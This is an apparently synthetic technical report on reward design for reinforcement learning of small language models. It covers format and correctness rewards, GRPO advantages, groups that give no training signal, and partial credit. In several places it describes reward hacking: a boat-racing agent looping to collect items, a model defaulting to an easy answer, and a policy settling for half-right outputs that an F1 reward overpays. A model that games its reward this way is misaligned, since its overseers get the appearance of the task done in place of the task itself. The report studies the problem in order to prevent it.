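# Reward design pitfalls in reinforcement learning for small language models: partial credit, format rewards and exploration

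## How a scoring program trains a small language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of example answers. The model writes an output, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over outputs. This report calls one complete output sampled from the policy an attempt (most papers use "rollout").

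*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward functions by what produces the score: a second model trained on preference data, a language model acting as judge, or a fixed set of rules. With fixed rules, the reward function is usually a short program that compares an answer with a stored reference, runs unit tests or matches the text against a pattern. Such programs are consistent and need little compute, but the policy learns whatever they reward, even if the designer did not intend it.

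That makes them attractive for small models (up to about 8 billion parameters). Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, note that software agents and on-device systems increasingly rely on models of this size to cut delay, energy use and cost. Many of these systems pass the model's output straight to other software, so the output has to be correct and in the right format.

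### A calendar record

Take a model that must turn a request into a calendar entry. The prompt gives today's date, 9 March 2026, and asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo tomorrow at 3 pm about the budget. The model must reason inside one pair of tags and then, inside a second pair, return a record in JSON, a standard text format for named fields:

```
{"date": "2026-03-10", "start_time": "15:00",
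 "duration_minutes": 30, "attendee": "Leo", "topic": "budget"}
```

A parser, the code that pulls the answer out of the model's text, finds the second pair of tags and reads the record. The scoring program then computes two numbers. The format reward is 1 if both pairs of tags are in place and the record is valid JSON with the five expected field names, whatever their values, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward depends on the values. An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if all five values are right and 0 otherwise, while a partial-credit rule can give a partly correct record a score in between. For example, the scoring rule for the benchmark JSON Mode Eval in *Unmask the State* (2026) gives a valid but imperfect record the fraction of top-level fields that match, and gives invalid JSON 0.

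| Output | Format reward | Correctness, all-or-nothing | Correctness, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags in place, five values right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tags in place, duration 180 instead of 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Five values right, second pair of tags missing | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the parser | 0 or 1, depending on the parser |
| Tags in place, JSON lacks its closing brace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong duration comes from a real output. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a slightly larger version of this task. For a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced a record that was correct except for its duration, which was 180. A calendar program would accept this record and book the meeting for the wrong length of time.

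### The accuracy-plus-format recipe

The two-part reward spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a base model far above the small size range, giving equal weight to an accuracy reward and a format reward. The format reward rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek said the tags make the reasoning easier to read and analyse, but did not argue that they make answers more accurate. The accuracy reward also depended on formatting, because the model had to put its final mathematical answer in a specified form, such as a box, so that a rule-based check could locate it. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

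Other groups quickly copied the recipe. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists fifteen open replications, eight of which combine accuracy and format rewards. Six of the eight replications with 7 billion parameters or fewer used the combination, including TinyZero, Mini-R1 and Logic-RL, compared with two of the seven larger ones. The recipe became a default for small models based on a result from a huge one, and according to the survey, nobody had run a rigorous ablation (a comparison with and without the component) to show that the format reward helps.

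Recent papers still give separate rewards for format and correctness. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of self-correction in Korean, gives +2 or −2 for correctness and +1 or −1 for the reasoning tags. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) adds up a format reward, a length reward and an accuracy reward, each worth 0 or 1.

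### One training step

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a variant of an older method called PPO. PPO trains a second network, a critic, to estimate how well an output is going. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares attempts with one another, which saves a good deal of memory.

A step begins with sampling. For one prompt the training software draws a group of attempts from the policy, say eight. Sampling is random, so the eight usually differ. The parser and the scoring program give each attempt a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

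$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage measures how many standard deviations an attempt's reward is above or below the group mean.

Suppose two of the eight calendar records are fully correct and the reward is all-or-nothing. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, a formula that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts at the centre of its analysis. For two out of eight it comes to $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Rounding aside, the eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

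The training software then changes the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more probable and attempts with negative ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Every token (word fragment) in an attempt has the same advantage, so if a record is wrong only in its duration and gets a negative advantage, the update also makes the correct date, time, attendee and topic less probable.

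GRPO limits how far training moves the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio since sampling. An optional penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) omit the penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that it mainly serves to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based scorer doesn't need it because its accuracy doesn't depend on how far the policy has drifted.

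### What the advantage ignores

Because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, the absolute size of the rewards drops out. Replace every reward $r_i$ by $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$, the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, and

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains small models to imitate online shoppers, gives this proof to show that it makes no difference whether failures earn 0 or a negative number. In its example, one attempt out of four succeeds, and rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, −1, −1, −1. Lowering the failure score to −10 also leaves the advantages unchanged.

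Zhang and colleagues add that the result holds as long as the ranking of the rewards stays the same. That is true for two reward levels but not for three. In a group with two correct records, two partly correct ones and four failures, partly correct records that earn 0.8 have an advantage of +0.77, so training makes them more likely. If they earn 0.2 instead, the ranking is the same but their advantage is −0.24, so training makes them less likely. The spacing between levels therefore matters, and only shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the advantages unchanged.

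The same algebra makes published scoring rules easier to compare. When each attempt's reward is the sum of its parts, the Korean study's ±2 for correctness and ±1 for tags gives exactly the advantages of a rule that pays 2 for a correct answer, 1 for correct tags and 0 for failing at either. Correctness counts double there, whereas DeepSeek weighted the two equally. (This assumes that the trainer adds the rewards before normalising; some methods normalise each one separately.)

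A common variant, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits the division by $\sigma$ and uses $r_i - \mu$ alone, so the two correct attempts out of eight get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. Adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, but doubling every reward now doubles every advantage. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by $\sigma$ because it gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never solves, where rewards vary little. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by output length, which penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

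That extra weight may help a weak model. In the analysis that starts from the group standard deviation, a group's effect on the model is proportional to $\sigma$ under GRPO and to $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Other things equal, a prompt with one success in eight has 66% of the effect of an evenly split one under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives some evidence for dividing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 87.1% on the harder part of a school-mathematics set with per-prompt division and 84.2% without any division, averaged over three runs. A group whose rewards are all equal has no effect under either version, because every $r_i - \mu$ is zero.

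### Exploration and reward hacking

Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy sampled. If none of the eight attempts contains the right date, no reward setting can reinforce it. Exploration, the range of different outputs the policy samples, therefore limits what the model can learn. In the extreme case, according to Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that cannot sample even one correct solution, because there is no signal. Once a model succeeds on some prompts, reinforcing those answers can also make good answers to other prompts more likely, because all outputs share the same parameters.

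The basic control over exploration is the sampling temperature, a number that flattens the distribution over next tokens when high and sharpens it when low. Yang and colleagues point out that this exploration has no direction. A higher temperature produces more varied text, but not necessarily different ways of solving the problem. Training tends to make the output less varied. In Ghosh and colleagues' runs on school mathematics, the output became less random for all three models they trained.

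Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Yang and colleagues retell the standard example, a boat-racing game in which the reward counted collected items as well as winning. The trained agent circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

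Fixed scoring rules also leave gaps. Each Shop-R1 output is a JSON record naming the shopper's next action, and the easiest action is to leave the site, because it has no further fields to fill in. Zhang and colleagues increased the rewards for harder actions to discourage models from defaulting to the easy one. Even so, about 95% of their 0.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers were predictions that the shopper would leave. Its exact-match accuracy was 27.72%, the same as their 3-billion-parameter model's, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

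### Why small models are the hard case

Small models often fail at the format and the task separately. Ray prompted three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer simple synthetic problems in JSON. Of the outputs, 61.5% had a valid structure and 19.7% contained the right answer, but only 12.0% were usable, meaning the answer was right and the program could read it. The gap was wider on two-step arithmetic, where 32.2% of answers were right but only 3.3% were usable. A format reward and a correctness reward would score these models very differently.

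Constrained decoding enforces the structure from outside the model by blocking any token that would break the JSON. In Ray's tests, it brought validity to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

Merely asking for tags in the prompt can eliminate most of a model's correct attempts before the first update. Liu and colleagues gave mathematics questions to two base Qwen2.5-Math models, once as bare questions and once with DeepSeek's instructions about reasoning and answer tags. With the instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model's average across five benchmarks fell from 38.2% to 0.0%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 33.1% to 7.9%. An instruction-tuned model would probably lose less accuracy, since these base models were perhaps pretrained on plain question-and-answer text.

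Hardware is the other constraint. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts for each of 32 questions per step, or 512 in total. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which trained models to assign hospital billing codes on three to five GPUs, also used 512 attempts per step but divided them into 64 groups of eight. Groups of four to eight are common on this kind of equipment. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that larger groups were better per training question, but small groups were preferable when compute was limited.

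Whether a small group hurts depends on the model. Ghosh and colleagues compared groups of 4 and 16 on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 70.8% to 73.2% on the MATH-500 test with groups of 4, and to 75.7% with groups of 16. Their 7-billion-parameter model did better with the smaller groups on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, scoring 40.3% with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16. Each setting had two runs, so the safest conclusion is that no single group size suits every small model.

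The starting success rate, the probability that the policy produces a fully correct output before training, matters most. Model size does not determine it. With a plain prompt, Ray's 1.5-billion-parameter model got 91.5% of its calendar records right, so reinforcement learning would have had many correct outputs to reinforce. Fully correct outputs can be much rarer when records have many fields. If a model gets each of five fields right half the time, independently, it gets the whole record right about 3% of the time. In Shop-R1, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model matched the shopper's action exactly in 0.32% of cases. If every prompt were equally hard, only about one in forty groups of eight attempts would contain a correct one.

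## All-or-nothing rewards and groups that teach nothing

The one-in-forty estimate for Shop-R1 follows from a short formula. A group whose rewards are all equal (a zero-variance group) produces no reward-driven update, so under an all-or-nothing reward the model learns only from mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly, and suppose the $G$ attempts are independent. They all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The rest of the time the group is mixed:

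$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | Mixed groups, $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 0.99 gives the same figures as 0.01. When successes are rare, the chance of a mixed group is about $Gp$. Doubling the group size then doubles the share of mixed groups but also doubles the attempts per group, so each mixed group still takes about $1/p$ attempts.

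*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, gives the example of a 6% success rate with groups of eight attempts. About 61% of groups then have no variance in reward, nearly all of them because every attempt failed.

These figures apply to a single prompt. Training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so putting the average success rate into the formula underestimates the share of groups with no variance. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 0.5 and no mixed groups. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that using the average never overestimates this share. They also logged the groups while training a 9-billion-parameter model, just above the small range, on school mathematics with groups of four. For the model's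 starting accuracy of about 25%, the formula gives a share of 32%, but the actual share was 69%. Every attempt failed in 55% of the groups, and every attempt succeeded in 14.5%.

### Why structured outputs suffer most

A structured output is fully correct only if every part is correct. Suppose a record has ten fields, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct record is that probability raised to the tenth power.

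| Each field right | Whole record right | Mixed groups, $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 97% |
| 80% | 11% | 60% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Most groups are still useful at 80% accuracy per field, but only about one in 128 is useful at 50%. A model at 50% still fills in five of the ten fields correctly on average. However, a record with nine correct fields earns the same 0 as an empty one, so training cannot favour the better record.

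The table probably underestimates somewhat how often records are fully correct. The multiplication treats errors in different fields as independent, but real errors tend to occur together because one misreading of a request can spoil several fields.

The same problem occurs when medical answers are marked against a checklist. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers (0.35%) earned anything under a pass/fail reward. Some answers that earned 0 had checklist scores of around 90%. The answers came in 1,000 groups of six, so at most 21 groups could have produced an update. Graded versions of the reward were above zero for 62% of answers.

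### Runs with no signal

The clearest small-model case is in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a user's past conversations, using notes retrieved from those conversations. Their single 48 GB GPU had room for groups of four. They started with an exact-match reward, which is 1 only if the answer is identical to the stored one. Earlier work on such agents had used this reward with groups of about 128.

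The task reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps. The model could earn points only for its tags, and those were worth at most 0.2.

One of the test questions suggests how exact match can fail here. It asks which music streaming service the user has been using, and the stored answer is "Spotify". A trained model replied with a fourteen-word sentence that correctly named Spotify, which exact match scores as 0. He and colleagues replaced exact match with word-overlap F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the stored answer) with recall (the share of the stored words that the model produced). Here precision is 1/14 and recall is 1, so

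$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{14} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{14} + 1} \approx 0.13$$

A shorter answer would score higher, which gives training a direction. With the new reward, task reward averaged 0.23 at step 5 and varied enough to train on. The final gains were small. The best of three training sets raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another. The new reward restored a training signal but did not produce a good memory agent.

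Exact-match rewards sometimes provide enough signal for training. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares the same two kinds of reward on a 3-billion-parameter model that learns to use tools. Average exact-match accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0% with the exact-match reward and 48.2% with word overlap. The model was trained with PPO, whose critic supplies the baseline, so a success or failure can produce an update without a contrasting attempt in the same group. The model also evidently found many exact matches, while the memory agent found none.

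*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many runs, describes two that looked alike on the dashboard. In the first, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task at all. The second trained a 32-billion-parameter model, much larger than the small models covered here, on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per prompt. Both the reward and the loss were exactly zero on about 70% of its steps. Verma had drafted the order to stop this run before looking at the other steps, where the average reward was 0.48 and the model was learning.

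Those two numbers also show how much the prompts varied in difficulty. Counting all steps equally, the overall success rate was about 0.3 × 0.48, or 14%. If every prompt had been that hard, all eight attempts would have failed in only about 30% of groups.

### Telling starvation from mastery

When a reward curve stops rising, the model may have mastered its prompts or run out of groups to learn from. The share of zero-variance groups helps to distinguish a run that is still learning from one that has stalled, but it does not show the cause. With groups of eight, 66% of groups have zero variance whether the model succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. Verma therefore logs all-wrong and all-right groups separately. The readings below follow that advice, with a row added for the case where both kinds are common.

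| Groups in the log | Likely state | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly all wrong | Starved: the prompts are too hard | Easier prompts, or a reward with more levels |
| Mostly all right | Mastered | Harder prompts, or stop |
| Many of both, few mixed | Easy prompts mastered, hard ones out of reach | Add prompts of middling difficulty |
| Many mixed, low average reward | Still learnable | Keep training |

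Reading a few of the failed attempts before acting on the first row can show whether the parser is rejecting correct answers. That also produces all-zero groups, and easier prompts won't fix it. Verma advises continuing if held-out accuracy is still improving, even when most groups are unanimous, because the few mixed groups may be driving the improvement.

The share should be calculated from the correctness reward alone. In the memory-agent run, differences in tag points could have given a group some variance in total reward even though every answer scored 0. The loss is also a poor guide, because a penalty for drifting from the reference copy can keep changing it even when there is no reward signal.

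Checking the success rate before training takes little compute. Sampling eight attempts for each of 64 prompts gives 512 attempts, and if none succeeds, the average success rate is probably below 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence). Verma recommends deciding before launch how many steps to allow without a success or a mixed group before ending the run.

Even when most groups start with mixed rewards, the learning signal can fade during training. In *SEVA* (2026), a fact-checking model had to return valid JSON containing the right label, and 37% of its attempts did so before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, the formula gives a mix of successes and failures in 97% of groups of eight. After 350 steps, the standard deviation of rewards within groups had shrunk to about 0.05 and the updates had almost vanished.

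### Many failures, few successes

When successes are rare, even the mixed groups are lopsided. Most contain one success and seven failures. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, calculate how often an attempt gets an advantage of each sign:

$$P(A>0) = p\,(1-p^{G-1}), \qquad P(A<0) = (1-p)\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\bigr)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, 10% of attempts get a positive advantage and 47% get a negative one. As $p$ approaches zero, the ratio of negative to positive advantages approaches seven to one.

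Sana and colleagues worry that so many negative updates suppress reasoning that was partly useful. This makes sense for structured outputs, where a record with nine of ten fields correct shares most of its text with the right answer. Their method, Hysteretic Policy Optimization (HPO), multiplies every negative advantage by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also drops the division by the standard deviation and scales the update by the average attempt length instead of each attempt's own length. An adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, with a minimum of 0.4.

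Counting positive and negative advantages overstates the imbalance, though, because advantages within a group sum to zero. The positive and negative totals are therefore always equal in size, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows for all-or-nothing rewards. Without the division by $\sigma$, one success in eight gets +0.875 and each of the seven failures gets −0.125, for a total of −0.875. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 cuts the failures' total to −0.35. HPO therefore tilts the update towards the successes, and the case for it depends on whether that improves training.

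It worked well on one task. After a round of supervised training, Sana and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in 5G networks. Adaptive HPO reached a reward of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for GRPO. With fixed weights, the reward was 0.83 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.72 at $\alpha = 1$. Since $\alpha = 1$ keeps HPO's other two changes, the reweighting must account for most of the gain. Ignoring failures ($\alpha = 0$) gave 0.71, and the model's outputs shrank to an average of 16 tokens.

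The results on Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers must be combined to reach a target, are more mixed. On the version with four numbers, a 7-billion-parameter model finished at 0.65 with adaptive HPO and 0.58 with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, adaptive HPO led 0.54 to 0.40 after 200 steps, but both methods had reached 0.58 by step 1,000. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the differences were 0.03 or less. HPO looks most useful for speeding up early learning. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes a related change that enlarges the advantages of rare correct answers on hard prompts instead of shrinking those of failures.

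Neither change does anything for an all-wrong group. Its advantages are zero, and multiplying them by a weight leaves them at zero.

### Discarding groups and sampling more

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling to remove zero-variance groups. It drops every prompt whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, then draws more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. This keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, so the updates are less noisy. On a 32-billion-parameter model, adding dynamic sampling on top of four other changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

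The discarded attempts still use compute. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, the trainer must sample about 13 groups, or 103 attempts, to keep one group. For the ten-field record at 50% per field, it needs about 1,000 attempts. If the success rate is zero on every prompt, the batch never fills.

When prompts vary in difficulty, the batch does fill, but mostly with prompts the model can already solve some of the time. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that a model never learns to solve hard prompts if the trainer keeps discarding them. They instead sample more attempts for those prompts, in one version until enough attempts succeed. Their evidence is a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that solved 26.5% of a set of problems in one attempt and 81.3% within 256. Many of the prompts that looked impossible in a small group had a low but nonzero success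 rate. Xiong and colleagues report that training converged up to twice as fast for the same total amount of sampling.

Nie and colleagues tried larger groups on their 9-billion-parameter model. It improved from 25.5% to only 28.4% with groups of four and the usual normalised advantage, but to 81.7% with groups of eight. The gain from larger groups is much bigger than the formula would suggest, since at a 25% success rate the share of mixed groups rises only from 68% to 90%, and I would not count on a similar gain elsewhere.

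They also tested a fixed comparison point, where every correct attempt gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1, regardless of the rest of the group. This raised accuracy with groups of four to 73.8%, averaged over seven runs. An all-wrong group now produces an update, which lowers the probability of the sampled answers and raises the total probability of all others.

All of these methods need the model to have some chance of success. A trainer needs about $3/p$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct output. That is 300 attempts at a 1% success rate and 3,000 for the ten-field record at 50% per field. When $3/p$ far exceeds the sampling budget, $p$ is effectively zero. Discarding groups then only removes prompts, and resampling produces more failures. The fixed comparison point fails too, because making a few wrong answers less likely spreads their probability over a vast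 number of other outputs, almost all of which are also wrong.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for this limit in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by sampling 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. A model at this limit needs easier data, a warm-up on worked examples or a reward with more levels.

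### The case for all-or-nothing rewards

There is a strong argument for an all-or-nothing reward when the model already succeeds often enough. The average reward is the success rate, so the policy can raise its reward only by succeeding more often. Half-right outputs earn nothing, so the policy has no reason to settle for them. DAPO scores only the final answer, partly because learned reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking. An all-or-nothing reward still depends on a reliable check, because wrong code can earn full marks if the unit tests are weak.

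*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model that calls software tools. The all-or-nothing reward required the right tags, function name and arguments. The partial-credit reward gave failed calls 0.2 for correct reasoning tags and another 0.2 for correct function names. On the realistic part of a tool-calling benchmark, the all-or-nothing model scored 80.38% and the partial-credit model 76.61%. A model given partial credit for the tags alone scored 79.64%, so most of the drop appeared when function names also earned points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, although final scores alone cannot confirm that.

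Starvation was unlikely in that experiment because the untrained model already got more than 60% of the realistic calls right. At 60%, by the formula, 98% of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect calls. The same method produced only limited gains for models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. This is consistent with those models rarely making a fully correct call, though weaker models could also fall short for other reasons. *ToolRL* (2025) reports the opposite result on tool calls, with finer-grained rewards producing better models.

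## Partial credit and why a policy can stop at half-right answers

Partial credit, which scores a partly correct output between the lowest and highest reward, gives a model something to learn from when it rarely earns full reward. But it can also give the highest average reward to a policy that does the task badly. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and two candidate words each have a 50% chance of being right. Naming one of them earns 0.5 on average under either an all-or-nothing rule or word-overlap F1. Naming both earns 0 under the all-or-nothing rule but always earns 0.67 under F1 (precision 1/2, recall 1). The best policy under F1 is therefore to name both, and longer training only makes the model do so more reliably.

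Verma reports a run where a graded reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell, so the policy was apparently trading fully correct answers for partly correct ones. Verma still recommends graded rewards for hard problems, as long as a higher score always requires getting closer to the right answer. F1 doesn't meet this condition in the example above, because a policy that names both words is no closer to knowing the answer.

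Partial credit can also make the best policy much slower to reach without changing which policy is best. If half-right outputs earn 0.5 and correct ones earn 1, a policy that always answers correctly still has the highest possible reward. But in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that training can stall at the half-right outputs for an arbitrarily long time.

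### Probability times advantage

Their basic setting has one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output has a logit, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. If the outputs share nothing, so that changing one logit leaves the others alone, the logit of output $y$ grows at the rate

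$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. The term in brackets is the advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The growth rate (the "push" below) is therefore probability times advantage, and a common output with a small advantage can get a bigger push than a rare output with a large one.

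Suppose the policy writes one correct output with probability 0.01 and one half-right output with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.59 of the probability is spread over 590 wrong outputs at 0.001 each. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. The push on each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079 for the correct output and 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.116 for the half-right one, about 15 times as much.

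Because probabilities must sum to one, an output's probability rises only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push. Here that average is 0.046, so the correct output's probability falls even though its push is positive and its logit is rising. The table compares this with a reward of 0 for the half-right output. Changes in probability are relative to the output's current probability, per unit of training time, measured at the start of training.

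| Output | Starting probability | Push, half-right earns 0.5 | Change in probability | Push, half-right earns 0 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | +0.0079 | −3.8% | +0.0099 | +1.1% |
| Half-right | 0.4 | +0.116 | +7.0% | −0.0040 | −0.25% |
| Each wrong output | 0.001 | −0.0002 | −4.7% | −0.00001 | +0.15% |

If we follow the equations forward with half credit, the half-right output reaches 90% probability after about 30 units of time, while the correct output falls from 1% to about 0.2%. When the half-right output is this dominant, the correct output starts to recover only once it is about half as probable as all the wrong outputs combined, and at this stage they are still about 50 times as probable as it is. Without half credit, the correct output reaches 90% after about 110 units.

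GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not remove the imbalance, because it scales every push on a prompt by the same factor and the ratio stays at 15 to 1.

The size of the partial credit also matters. In this example, the correct output gains probability at first if the half-right one earns less than about 0.11. Below about 0.06, the correct output also gets a larger push than the half-right one. A reward of 0.5 is well above both thresholds. These thresholds depend on the starting probabilities, so no fixed partial reward is safe for every prompt.

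Reward variance before training does not show whether a policy will stop at half-right answers. The standard deviation of the rewards starts at 0.26 with half credit and 0.10 without it, which makes half credit look like the better training signal. Shang and colleagues point out that the variance is also higher under partial credit in their theorem. The variance collapses later, when the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output.

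### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in Shang and colleagues compares two training runs from the same starting policy. In one, the mediocre output gets its middling reward; in the other, it gets the lowest reward. Let $t_{\text{med}}$ and $t_{\text{low}}$ be the times the two runs take to bring the true average reward within a chosen margin of the best possible. The margin has to be small enough that always giving the mediocre output doesn't qualify. For any length of time $T$, however large,

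$$t_{\text{med}} - t_{\text{low}} \ge T$$

as long as the correct output's starting probability $p$ is small enough. The proof first shows that the correct output keeps losing probability until the policy is almost entirely concentrated on the mediocre one. There the gradient nearly vanishes, because a policy that almost always writes the same output sees almost no difference in reward. Escaping takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while the run without middling credit needs at most order $p^{-1}$.

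Those exponents are close together, so making the correct output a million times rarer raises the guaranteed minimum ratio between the two times by a factor of only about 2.9, ignoring constants. The real delay can be much longer.

The theorem's full assumptions are also narrow. It requires one best output, one mediocre output with a positive reward, and the same reward, zero or less, for every other output. It also limits the starting probabilities, and the limits depend on the rewards. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the correct output must start with a probability below about eight in a million, and the wrong outputs must start with a combined probability between 2.5% and 5%. The mediocre output therefore starts at 95% or more, so the theorem covers a policy that already gives the half-right answer nearly every time. It does not apply to the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4. The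 growth rule, however, holds for any starting probabilities.

Shang and colleagues also simulated less extreme cases, with five outputs and rewards of 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre output started with probability 0.5 and the best with 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. Each time, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated there. When they changed the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The delay was longest when the best output started at 0.05. By the growth rule, the initial push on the mediocre output is then eight times that on the best, but only 2.5 times when the best starts at 0.15. Simulations with sampled outputs instead of exact gradients showed the same trend.

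### The price of removing partial credit

The comparison so far favours dropping the half credit, but it assumes that every possible output contributes to every update. In practice, each update uses only sampled outputs. If the correct output has a probability of 0.01, it is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples, and those groups provide no learning signal under an all-or-nothing reward.

With half credit, more than 98% of groups contain different rewards. A typical group has three half-right attempts, each with an advantage of +1.29, and five wrong ones, each with an advantage of −0.77. This gives the run plenty of signal, but nearly all of it favours the half-right output. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single correct attempt in a group gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$.

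*AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to solve Sudoku puzzles shown as images, uses an all-or-nothing reward with an added format term. Its developers tried rewarding partly correct grids and found that this reinforced attempts that satisfied local constraints but violated global ones. Sudoku is an especially bad fit for partial credit because one wrong digit can make the whole grid impossible to complete. To deal with starvation, they postponed puzzles until the model had a reasonable chance of solving them.

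### Two constraints, one learned

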